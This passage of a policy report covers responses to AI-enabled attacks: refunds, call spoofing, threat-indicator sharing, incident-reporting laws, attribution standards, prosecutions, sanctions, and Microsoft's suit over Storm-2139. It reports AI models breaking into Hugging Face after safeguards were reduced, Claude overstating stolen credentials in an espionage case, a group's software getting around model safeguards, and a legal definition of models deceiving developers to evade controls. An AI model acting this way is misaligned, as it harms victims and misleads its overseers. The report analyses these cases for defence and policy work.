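None of these schemes would have covered Arup, a large company whose employee sent the money. Where refunds are available, the victim doesn't have to wait for an arrest. British banks normally have to pay within five business days, though they can pause that deadline while they gather information. They can refuse to refund a grossly negligent customer, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

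Making the receiving bank pay half gives it a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. It also makes missed fraud more expensive, so a bank gains from stopping payments it is less sure are fraudulent. As a result, more honest customers will have payments held.

A British bank that delays a payment must tell the customer why and what to do next, unless the law forbids it, and must cover any interest or charges the delay causes. An account holder can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Someone whose identity a gang has used may face longer-lasting problems, because a record of suspected mule activity in Cifas, a fraud database that British banks share, can stay there for six years and make it hard to open another account. The bank should therefore find out who controlled the account before it files such a record.

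### Telephone companies

Telephone companies can block numbers and suspend lines, but callers can fake the number that appears on a phone. If the fraudster in Ghent displayed the director's real number, blocking it would cut off the director. Before blocking a number, a company needs to check whether the call came from that number's line.

American phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to vouch for the caller's right to use the number. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice that discouraged them from voting in a primary election. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls with the highest level of assurance without checking that the caller had the right to use the displayed number, which belonged to someone else. The company later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty.

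US rules require companies that block calls to provide a free contact point for callers who think their calls were blocked by mistake. If a fraudster spoofs a clinic's number and the clinic's own calls are blocked as a result, the clinic needs a quick answer, because its patients may not know it has been trying to reach them.

### When the attacker runs an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw the download and put better safeguards in the next version, but it can't switch off copies that people already have. If an attacker runs one of those copies privately, the developer has no account to ban.

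Attackers can also use a commercial model to build a system that runs without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, which ended Claude's part in the design work. The platform runs on local models, so the ban did not affect its monitoring of people.

Other companies can still act, because the attacker needs more than a model. If the Rotterdam agent had run on a private model, the Finnish host could have disconnected its server just as quickly. A company that rents out computing power for AI can also cut off a customer who runs the model on its machines, though it may need a victim's report first because it doesn't normally read its customers' model output. Influence operations need accounts on social platforms, and fraudsters need somewhere to receive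 money. An intruder who has already copied the victim's files may need nothing more from any of these companies. The victim then has to close the way in, replace the stolen passwords and warn the people whose data was copied.

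## Reporting, sharing and publishing an attribution

Companies that have cut off an attacker often hold evidence that others could use. They can give it to the authorities, other companies or the public, and each needs something different.

In the Rotterdam case, police need records that could lead to a person, such as the logins to the Ohio studio's account. The freight company can also give police a name to check even if it isn't sure the name is right. Other shipping companies need something to search for, such as the address of the server in Finland. Customers whose data the intruder copied need a warning. If anyone publicly accuses the contractor or the ministry, the public needs enough evidence to judge the accusation.

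### Indicators first, names later

An attacker can change an address in minutes, so an indicator of compromise may be worthless by the time investigators are sure about it, whereas an attacker's name is usually just as useful a month later. Mistakes about indicators also do less harm than mistakes about names. Suppose the freight company shares 20 suspicious addresses and only eight are hostile. Companies that block all 20 for a day keep out eight hostile servers and lose contact with 12 harmless ones. If the freight company instead published 20 names and was right about only eight, it would falsely accuse 12 people.

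Senders can share indicators immediately, even at low confidence, as long as they state how confident they are. STIX, a common format for threat data, has fields for a confidence score and an expiry date, which is needed because a server used in an attack may later pass to someone else. Senders can also attach a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how widely the information may be shared, from red (recipients only) to clear (anyone may publish it).

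Anthropic's September 2026 report identifies a domain imitating the French national police where frkoo, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, sold stolen payment-card records. A bank can search its own logs for that domain without knowing frkoo's real name.

Some indicators identify people, including innocent ones. A provider that finds a stolen API key can share the key's hash, which lets other companies recognise the key without being able to use it or learn who owns it.

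Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts about AI agents to give addresses and file hashes low priority, because an agent can easily change them. They cite CrowdStrike's finding that 79% of the attacks it detected in 2025 used no malware, which leaves few files to fingerprint. They would rather share techniques, sequences of actions and the ways an agent uses its tools. That is sensible for detecting a group over several months, but a description of behaviour takes longer to write than a list of addresses and matches more innocent activity. A company can send the addresses the same day and the description when it is ready.

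### Who has to report what

Most reporting laws apply either to the victim of an attack or to the developer of a very powerful AI model.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
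| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The same | The same | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services; the same 24-hour rule |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days under the code, to the EU's AI Office |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that control personal data | A breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, to the data protection authority; the people affected too, if the risk to them is high |
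| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | A significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification and a month for a final report, to the national authority or response team |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | A material cyber incident | Four business days after the company decides that it is material, in a public filing |

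CIRCIA, a 2022 US law, requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The requirement takes effect on the date set in the law's implementing rule. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The two state AI laws cover very little misuse by outsiders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three are failures of the developer's own security or control:

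- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include misuse but must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Arup fraud cost a fortieth of that amount. For a cyberattack to count as misuse, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". People approved the main steps in the GTG-1002 espionage case, so a similar attack would probably fall outside this definition however much damage it did.

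The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which finalised the RAISE Act, uses the same definition. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the new office can write rules requiring more information after an incident. Neither law requires a developer to say who was responsible. The standard report states the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Both laws exempt these reports from public records requests. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

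The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An outsider's misuse can therefore qualify at a much smaller scale than in California. It is less clear whether ordinary data theft qualifies, although data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The AI Act itself requires only that providers report "without undue delay". The voluntary code gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of the model's own security, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

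The freight company in Rotterdam would probably have to tell the Dutch data protection authority about the theft within 72 hours. The model provider, which may know which account the intruder used, might not have to tell anyone. If the provider hosts customers' content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to tell police promptly about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but the theft of a customer database seldom threatens either.

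*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report confirmed intrusions with an identifiable victim would do this better than a duty to report all misuse, because Anthropic alone bans so many accounts that no agency could read a report on each. The narrower duty would produce far fewer reports and would cover the cases in which a provider's logs help most.

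### Voluntary channels

For now, most sharing by AI developers is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that its membership is small and entirely American, and that its rules exclude cloud companies that don't develop frontier models. This exclusion matters less because Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest clouds, are all members. But neither the Finnish host in the Rotterdam case nor a Chinese developer of open-weight models could join.

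The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Such centres already exist for banks, electricity companies and other sectors. Mittelsteadt and colleagues still treated the AI-ISAC as a proposal in May 2026. They expect companies to hesitate to give a government-run centre their customers' conversations. They also worry about its funding and about the limits of a national body when attacks cross borders.

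They propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE) instead. Industry would run it, ideally with government money, and its members would include model providers and cloud companies from many countries. In the Rotterdam case, the provider might report an account that sends commands at unusual speed, and the Finnish host might report a server with matching traffic. Neither signal means much alone, but the exchange's analysts would connect them and alert the companies under attack, including companies that aren't members.

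The model for this is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat scams. It has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to the organisations that receive them. This is good evidence that rival companies will share data, but the 60% figure doesn't show whether the new signals are correct or useful. Scam signals are also much easier to share than evidence about agents. A fraudulent web address reveals little about innocent people, whereas a conversation with an AI model may contain a customer's medical history or a victim's passwords.

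Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite CRISP as an example of fast sharing. In this programme, electricity companies install devices that automatically send network traffic data to central analysts. It covers about 70% of the North American electricity market. An ACE could put similar sensors where customers' programs connect to AI models, or it could collect data from its members' honeypots. The honeypots would be a better place to start, because sensors on customer traffic would monitor everyone to find a few attackers. With either method, an intruder who broke into the exchange could learn how all its members detect attacks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend a small pilot first.

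Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. Without a deadline or an agreed definition of a serious incident, it will be hard to tell whether a signatory has broken the promise.

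### Legal protection and its limits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has given legal protection to US companies that share threat data. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists protection from liability and antitrust claims, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and limits on how regulators can use the data. The act originally expired on 30 September 2025. After that, companies could still share data but without the protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset*.

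Congress has since revived the act through short extensions, the latest ending on 11 December 2026. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend it to 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul is about to lose the chair, so a longer renewal may become easier in 2027. Until then, a company that plans to join a permanent exchange can't be sure the protection will last as long as its membership.

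Even with the protection, a company can't share everything. The 2015 act requires it to remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. In the EU, an IP address can be personal data. Under the GDPR, network security is a legitimate reason to process such data, but the limits on data about criminal offences are much stricter. A European company can therefore share a list of hostile servers far more easily than a list of named suspects, which is another reason to send the indicators first. US law limits when communications companies may voluntarily give the government the content of customers' messages, with an exception for emergencies that threaten life. How far those limits apply to conversations with an AI model is unsettled.

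Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing threat data than companies sometimes suggest. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat data was unlikely to raise concerns. The risk grows if competitors exchange prices or customer lists, or agree to refuse service to the same customer. A provider can tell its rivals what an account did and let each decide whether to ban the customer. This also protects the customer, because the rivals don't automatically repeat one provider's mistake.

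### What a published attribution should contain

Outsiders can test an attribution only if the publisher gives them something to test. A good report contains:

- **The claim and its level:** whether the publisher is naming an account, a person, a group or a state, with a separate statement for each.
- **Likelihood and confidence:** both, for each claim.
- **The type of evidence:** for example, login records, reused code or the choice of victims, even if the publisher has to withhold details.
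- **Indicators:** enough technical traces for other analysts to compare the attack with their own data.
- **Alternatives:** which other explanations the analysts considered and why they rejected them.
- **Corrections:** a dated record of what the publisher got wrong and what would change its judgement.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 vary widely against this list.

| Publisher and claim | How sure | What outsiders can check | Main gap |
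|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025: a Chinese state-sponsored group ran GTG-1002 | High confidence, no likelihood | Almost nothing | Reasons and indicators |
| OpenAI, February 2026: a person associated with Chinese law enforcement planned a campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Stated as fact | The user's description of the campaign, against public posts | How OpenAI linked the user to law enforcement |
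| Google, May 2026: AI helped to find and write a criminal exploit | High confidence, no likelihood | The reasoning, from clues in the code | Separate confidence for finding and writing |
| Anthropic, September 2026: GTG-20006 fits reporting on Midnight Blizzard | Neither | Indicators, malware names and Microsoft's account of the same operation | Which features matched |

Anthropic's reporting improved between the first and last of these. OpenAI handled alternative explanations best, as when it declined to treat shared images alone as enough to link the campaign against US tariffs to an earlier Chinese operation. A reader learns more about an analyst's standards from a rejected link like this than from another statement of high confidence. Within a day, Anthropic openly corrected its figure for the speed of the GTG-1002 attack. The companies could add the missing likelihoods and confidence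 levels without revealing secrets.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues found similar faults. Reports often name a product, such as Claude Code, without the model version, and they rarely include specific indicators. Anthropic did not explain how it measured Claude's share of the work in GTG-1002, or whether it counted the human effort of building the system. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want industry bodies to write a common standard for such reports before each company's habits become fixed.

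### Secrecy and publicity

Publishers have good reasons to leave out some details. A detail may expose an informant or a way of detecting attackers, identify a victim that hasn't told its customers yet, or teach other attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts to describe how attackers got around a model's safeguards, but a public description could help thousands of people try the same trick. Developers should send the full description privately to other providers, which can fix the weakness, and tell the public only what kind of trick it was.

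A provider has less reason to keep an operation's indicators secret once it has shut the operation down. The attackers know they have lost their accounts and will probably abandon servers linked to those accounts anyway. Other victims may still find the old server addresses in their logs and discover a break-in. The provider may need to warn known victims before publishing, but that justifies a delay of only a few days.

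In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues published anonymised patterns, some of which also appeared in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Anthropic gave technical indicators and findings to partners in government and industry. This approach works well for research on trends, but it is not enough when a company publicly accuses a state, because the accused state and the public can't see what the partners saw.

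Critics also suspect developers of publishing these reports for publicity. A story about spies using Claude suggests that Claude is powerful and Anthropic is vigilant, and developers sell AI for cyber defence too. Developers do have this motive, but it doesn't make their reports false. Security firms have published attributions partly to win customers for many years, and rivals have been able to confirm much of their work because the reports contained indicators. A developer that wants to answer this criticism should publish evidence that a competitor could use to disprove the attribution.

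Publicity can also benefit the attacker. Participants in the Stimson Center's Geneva workshop asked whether naming a group might give it credibility. A small influence operation may gain more readers from a report than from its own posts. In such cases, the publisher can describe the method and give platforms the account names without repeating the false story in a headline.

### An independent attribution body

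If companies have commercial motives and governments have political ones, an independent body might be more credible than either. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) proposed one in *Stateless Attribution*, a study by the research organisation RAND. In their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium, technical experts from companies and universities would work with legal and policy specialists to investigate major attacks and publish the findings with the evidence. Governments would have no formal seats, so that no state could block a finding against itself. Microsoft, which had called for a similar body, paid for the study.

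Nobody has set up the consortium. The best evidence about states often comes from intelligence services, which are reluctant to give it to outsiders, and security firms sell much of what they know. If the consortium needed evidence from both, it would depend on the same services and firms it was meant to be independent of. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has had a team since 2018 that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but governments gave it that mandate by a vote, over Russia's objections. No comparable treaty organisation exists for cyberattacks.

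Smaller organizations have done part of this work. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has linked spyware to the companies that sell it and to their likely government customers, and publishes technical evidence that others can check. The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019, has collected data on attacks and on attributions others have made. At the Stimson Center's workshop in May 2026, participants were still discussing whether common standards of evidence were feasible or whether guidance would have to suffice. Guidance is the more realistic aim, since companies could adopt it without waiting for governments to agree.

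AI strengthens the case for outside review, because a single company may hold the decisive logs and nobody else can reproduce them. A developer that accuses a state could let a few reviewers check the evidence in confidence, as long as somebody else chooses the reviewers and they are free to publish any disagreement. This wouldn't require a full investigative body. In the GTG-1002 case, such reviewers could have examined the claimed overlap with earlier Chinese groups.

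## What police, courts and sanctions authorities can do

Companies largely decide how much evidence to share, but police and courts can force them to hand it over. Authorities can also freeze money, seize a website or send somebody to prison. Some of these steps legally require more evidence than others.

### Standards of proof

The table lists the main legal tests, roughly from easiest to hardest to meet. The investigative steps follow US law because many of the largest model providers are American.

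| Step | What the authority or claimant must show | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena (US) | The records are relevant to an investigation | Getting a customer's name, payment details and connection times |
| Court order for further records (US) | Specific facts give reasonable grounds to believe that the records matter to the case | Getting more detailed activity logs, but usually not the content of messages |
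| Search warrant (US) | Probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find evidence of a crime | Searching a home, a device or stored messages |
| Sanctions listing (UK) | Reasonable grounds to suspect that the target was involved | Freezing assets and refusing entry |
| Sanctions listing (US) | Reason to believe that the target meets the legal criteria | Freezing assets within US reach and barring Americans from dealing with the target |
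| Sanctions listing (EU) | A sufficiently solid factual basis for at least one of the stated reasons | Freezing assets and refusing entry |
| Indictment (US) | Probable cause that the accused committed a crime | An arrest warrant and extradition requests |
| Civil judgment | The claim is more likely true than not | Damages, court orders and forfeiture of property |
| Criminal conviction | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Fines and prison |

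These tests don't form an exact scale. For example, an indictment requires no higher probability than a search warrant, but the probability has to concern a particular person's guilt.

The law can allow authorities to act on much less evidence than they should want. A British minister can lawfully put somebody who is probably innocent on a sanctions list, as long as the suspicion is reasonable. A careful minister should want far more evidence, because the target can lose their bank account and job long before a judge looks at the case. US prosecutors already work to a higher standard than the law sets for indictments, because Justice Department policy requires them to bring charges only if they expect the admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction.

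In the shipping intrusions, analysts estimated a 74% probability that the contractor's 23-year-old employee ran the agent for group A. If a judge agreed, that would be enough for a civil judgment but not for a conviction. However, the judge may not be allowed to consider everything the analysts relied on.

### Turning a provider's logs into evidence

A provider may delete its logs before police know about them. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed against people who sold access to its AI service, says the service stores prompts and replies for up to 30 days. It doesn't store them for some approved customers.

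Police start by asking the AI provider to preserve its records. US law lets them require a communications provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they apply for a court order. It is unsettled whether this rule covers providers of AI models, but a provider that knows about a criminal investigation has good reason to comply anyway.

They then need a legal order for the records, normally a warrant if they want to read conversations. In the Rotterdam case, they could ask for the Ohio studio's requests during the four hours of the attack, the network addresses those requests came from, and any other requests containing the freight company's folder names. This narrow demand is easier to justify than one for the whole account, which would include the studio's work for its clients.

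The provider's staff copy the records and compute a hash of each file. Everyone who handles the copy afterwards signs for it, which creates a chain of custody. If the hash still matches at trial, nobody has changed the file since the staff copied it.

A matching hash doesn't show that the log was accurate when it was made, so somebody who knows the system has to explain how it records requests. In US courts, a written certificate from a qualified person can be enough, but if the defence disputes the records, an engineer may have to testify and answer questions about missing entries or wrong clocks.

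Prosecutors also have to connect the account to the accused. The logs would show that requests using the studio's key came from the server in Finland, but not who controlled the server. A laptop from the employee's home that contained the key and the agent's instructions would be much better evidence.

An agent's statements need checking too. Anthropic reported that in the GTG-1002 espionage case, Claude sometimes overstated its results and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. If the log contains the message "copied 40,000 customer records", prosecutors can use it to prove that the agent reported this, but they need the freight company's records to show that it happened.

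### Intelligence in court

An intelligence service might know from an informant that the ministry gave the contractor a list of targets. Prosecutors could rarely use this, because a defendant normally has the right to see the evidence and question the witnesses. Calling the informant to testify could put their life at risk. Presenting intercepted messages in court can reveal which channels a service can read, and British law bars most domestic intercepts from criminal trials.

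An analyst's conclusion that "Group A very likely did it" is also an opinion about evidence, whereas a criminal court expects to hear the evidence itself and reach its own conclusion.

US judges can let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, provided the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. If no summary meets that standard, prosecutors may have to choose between revealing the secret and dropping a charge. Prosecutors often do better to treat the intelligence as a lead and look for ordinary records that prove the same fact, such as a record of a payment from a ministry.

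Sanctions authorities have more freedom. The US Treasury can show classified material to a judge without showing it to the listed person, and British courts can hold closed hearings in which a security-cleared lawyer represents the target's interests. The EU relies mostly on public sources. These rules are one reason governments sanction people they don't prosecute.

### Requests across borders

Dutch police investigating the Rotterdam attack would need evidence from Finland, Ohio and the contractor's home country. The traditional way to get it is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence under its own laws. This often takes months, and the logs may be gone by then.

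The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, deals with that risk. It has more than 80 members, including the United States, the Netherlands and Finland, but not Russia or China. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point, and one member can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request. A 2022 protocol would also let investigators ask companies abroad directly for subscriber details, but in 2025 it still had fewer than the five ratifications it needs to take effect.

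The UN General Assembly adopted a broader convention in December 2024. About 70 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and Britain but not the United States. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and in early 2026 it was still far short of 40.

The UN convention could give investigators a way to seek help from countries that have not joined the Budapest Convention. It also covers electronic evidence of any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, which in some countries includes criticising the government. A state can refuse a request it believes targets someone for their political opinions, but this protects a dissident only if the state recognises the request's purpose.

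Some countries have agreed on faster routes. Since October 2022, British authorities have been able to order American companies directly to hand over data in serious cases. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in most EU countries have been able to order a service provider in another member state to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The Dutch police could use this to get data from the Finnish host. It is less clear whether they could use it for a model provider, because the EU rules cover services that carry users' messages or store their data, and some AI services don't clearly do either.

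None of this helps much if the contractor's government refuses to cooperate. Police may then have to wait until the employee travels.

### Microsoft's suit over Storm-2139

A company can sue attackers before it knows who they are. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using API keys stolen from its customers, including several American companies, to generate prohibited images with OpenAI's models. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had built software that let other people use the keys and get around the safeguards. People used the software to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

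In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that the court let the company seize a website the group depended on. After the case became public in January 2025, group members speculated online about who the defendants were and published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame each other. In February, Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

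In its complaint, Microsoft argued that a court in Virginia should have power over the group because it used .org and .net web addresses, whose registries are in Virginia, and saved its images on a server there. Microsoft sued under the US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and under laws on copyright, trademarks and racketeering. The hacking claim required a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and Microsoft counted the cost of its own investigation toward that amount.

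Microsoft says it identified people through "investigation and discovery". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can demand information from others, such as the company that hosts a suspect's account. This power is the main advantage of suing, because an email provider that would ignore a letter from Microsoft has to answer a subpoena.

The members' accusations against each other were useful leads but poor evidence, since the accusers had an obvious reason to shift the blame. Microsoft published some of these messages, but not the evidence linking each alias to a named person. The claims against the four are allegations that they are entitled to contest.

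The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that Microsoft also withheld the names of two suspects, one in Illinois and one in Florida. According to the complaint, Microsoft dropped its claims against the Illinois resident in case of criminal proceedings, but kept the right to sue again. Parallel civil and criminal cases can interfere with each other, because a suspect may see evidence early through the civil case, or refuse to answer questions in it for fear of prosecution.

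Defendants abroad often don't appear in court. Courts still require plaintiffs to try to notify them, so in another case Microsoft addressed a public notice to the unidentified people behind malicious domains. If nobody responds, the court can decide the case by default. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) gave Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unnamed hackers from Thallium, a group linked to North Korea.

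A default judgment is useful for keeping control of seized domains, but it is poor evidence of who was responsible because the court treats the claimant's undisputed factual allegations as admitted.

The messages suggest that Microsoft's suit frightened some members, and Microsoft describes the reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. Microsoft would have to publish figures on stolen keys from before and after the suit to show that fewer people then abused its service.

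### The Prince Group case

Authorities used sanctions, an indictment and forfeiture together against the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. In October 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of its chairman, Chen Zhi, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions (Wong, 2025, *Cambodia's Prince Group Sanctioned By US and UK Over Global Fraud*). The US government also seized more than $15 billion in cryptocurrency. The case concerns forced labour, fraud and money laundering, and AI has no known role in it, but authorities could use the same measures against a network that relied on AI.

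Each measure needs different proof. The indictment concerns Chen's own conduct. Civil forfeiture is a case against the property, so the government doesn't have to convict anyone, but it must show that the money is more likely than not connected to crime. Other people who claim the money can contest the forfeiture. Authorities can sanction companies and assistants whom prosecutors might never charge.

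The United States imposed a third round of sanctions on 5 November 2026, against four people and 41 companies linked to Prince Group. *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to the Treasury, employees had tried to evade the first two rounds by moving money to shell companies, relatives and assistants. One official had transferred property and businesses to his wife. These transfers suggest that the sanctions did harm their targets, but they also show how quickly a sanctions list goes out of date.

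Cambodia arrested Chen and extradited him to China earlier in 2026. The status of his case there is unknown, and a US court can't try him while China holds him. The Prince Group rejected the accusations in 2025 but has largely stopped operating.

It is unclear how much the US measures contributed to this. Greig also credits pressure from China and Thailand for Cambodia's raids on the compounds, and Chen's extradition to China removed the group's leader. Some of the business may have moved. US prosecutors accuse another man of fleeing Cambodia after the crackdown and opening a scam compound in Madagascar, where he allegedly stole $516,695 from 74 cryptocurrency wallets.

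### Challenging a sanctions listing

A sanctions authority normally lists people without warning, so that they can't move their money first. They can object only afterwards.

In the United States, a listed person can ask the Treasury's sanctions office to remove them from its list, and can sue if it refuses. The judge decides only whether the office followed the law and had substantial evidence. In Britain, the person asks the minister to reconsider and can then go to the High Court. British judges also defer heavily to ministers. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the listing of Eugene Shvidler, a businessman sanctioned over his links to the oligarch Roman Abramovich, by four votes to one.

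EU courts look more closely at the facts. A listed person can write to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and can bring a case before the General Court within a little over two months. The Council then has to support at least one of its reasons for the listing with evidence.

The EU Council failed to justify its sanctions against Violetta Prigozhina, the mother of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the St Petersburg troll factory. The Council listed her in February 2022, describing her as the owner of companies linked to her son, and the General Court annulled the listing in March 2023. She had once held shares in one of the companies, but the Council had not shown that she still owned it or that she owned the others. That left only the family relationship, which the court found was not enough to justify the listing.

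The Council can list a person again after an annulment if it has better reasons. A year is a long time to live with frozen accounts, and people who can't afford a lawyer may never get a hearing.

AI companies' threat reports could create similar problems. If the Council listed the Rotterdam contractor because a model provider had "high confidence" that it was responsible, the contractor's lawyers would ask what that confidence was based on. The Council should therefore get the relevant logs, or at least a statement describing them, before it lists anyone.

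### Indicting people who are out of reach

An indictment can lead to an arrest years later if the accused travels. US agents caught Roman Seleznev, a Russian who stole payment-card data, in the Maldives in 2014, three years after a grand jury indicted him. He was sentenced to 27 years in prison. In October 2026, the Netherlands extradited a Chinese man accused of helping to run cryptocurrency scams from Cambodia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026).

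Keeping an indictment secret makes an arrest abroad more likely. In July 2025, Italian police at a Milan airport arrested Xu Zewei, whom US prosecutors accuse of hacking for Chinese state security. He had been indicted in November 2023, but the court had kept the indictment sealed. If prosecutors had announced it at once, he might have stayed at home.

These cases don't show what share of indictments lead to a trial, because the press reports arrests but not suspects who never leave their home country. The share is probably very low for serving military officers, whose employers can keep them there.

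Evidence that criminal charges change states' behaviour is mixed. In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' secrets. The security company FireEye later reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had started to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before China and the United States agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets. The timing suggests the indictment may have deterred some hacking. But China was also reorganising its military and pursuing corrupt officials, which could also explain the fall, and its hackers remained active. Charges seem to have deterred the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, even less. US prosecutors charged GRU officers in 2018 and 2020, and the agency still attacked Ukraine with the WhisperGate malware in 2022.

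An indictment also restricts people who are never arrested. They can't safely study, work or take a holiday in any country that might extradite them. The undergraduates in Hunan, who were looking for their first jobs, would lose more from this than a colonel with a state pension. A detailed public indictment can also give other governments evidence for their own sanctions, but it shows the attackers how investigators found them.

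Prosecutors should generally keep an indictment sealed while there is a realistic chance that the accused will travel. If there isn't, publishing it is more useful, mainly because this spreads evidence and limits the accused's options. Past cases give little reason to expect that it will lead a government to stop its hackers.

### When nobody intended the attack

These measures all assume that somebody meant to do harm. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, and nobody has produced evidence that its staff wanted them to break in. The legal dispute is therefore about what OpenAI knew and what precautions it took.

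The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly did what an autonomous AI agent did would have committed a crime, but that the question is more complex for the agent. Most US criminal laws require the accused to have acted knowingly, which Just Security explains means they were aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal. An AI model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would need to show that state of mind in a person or a company.

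Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think a case is possible. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to a part of the CFAA that covers damage caused recklessly. OpenAI had told capable models to exploit software flaws, reduced their safeguards and left them with a link to the outside world. The lawyers also cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and did more damage than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

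The argument has a gap because the law they cite requires the access itself to be intentional. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to contain its models. Prosecutors would have to persuade a court that an agent's choice to break in counts as its developer's intention, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent in such a case.

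Britain may have a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya points out that the country's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and asks whether releasing a harmful system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

California avoided most of this problem by bringing a civil case. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. It also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

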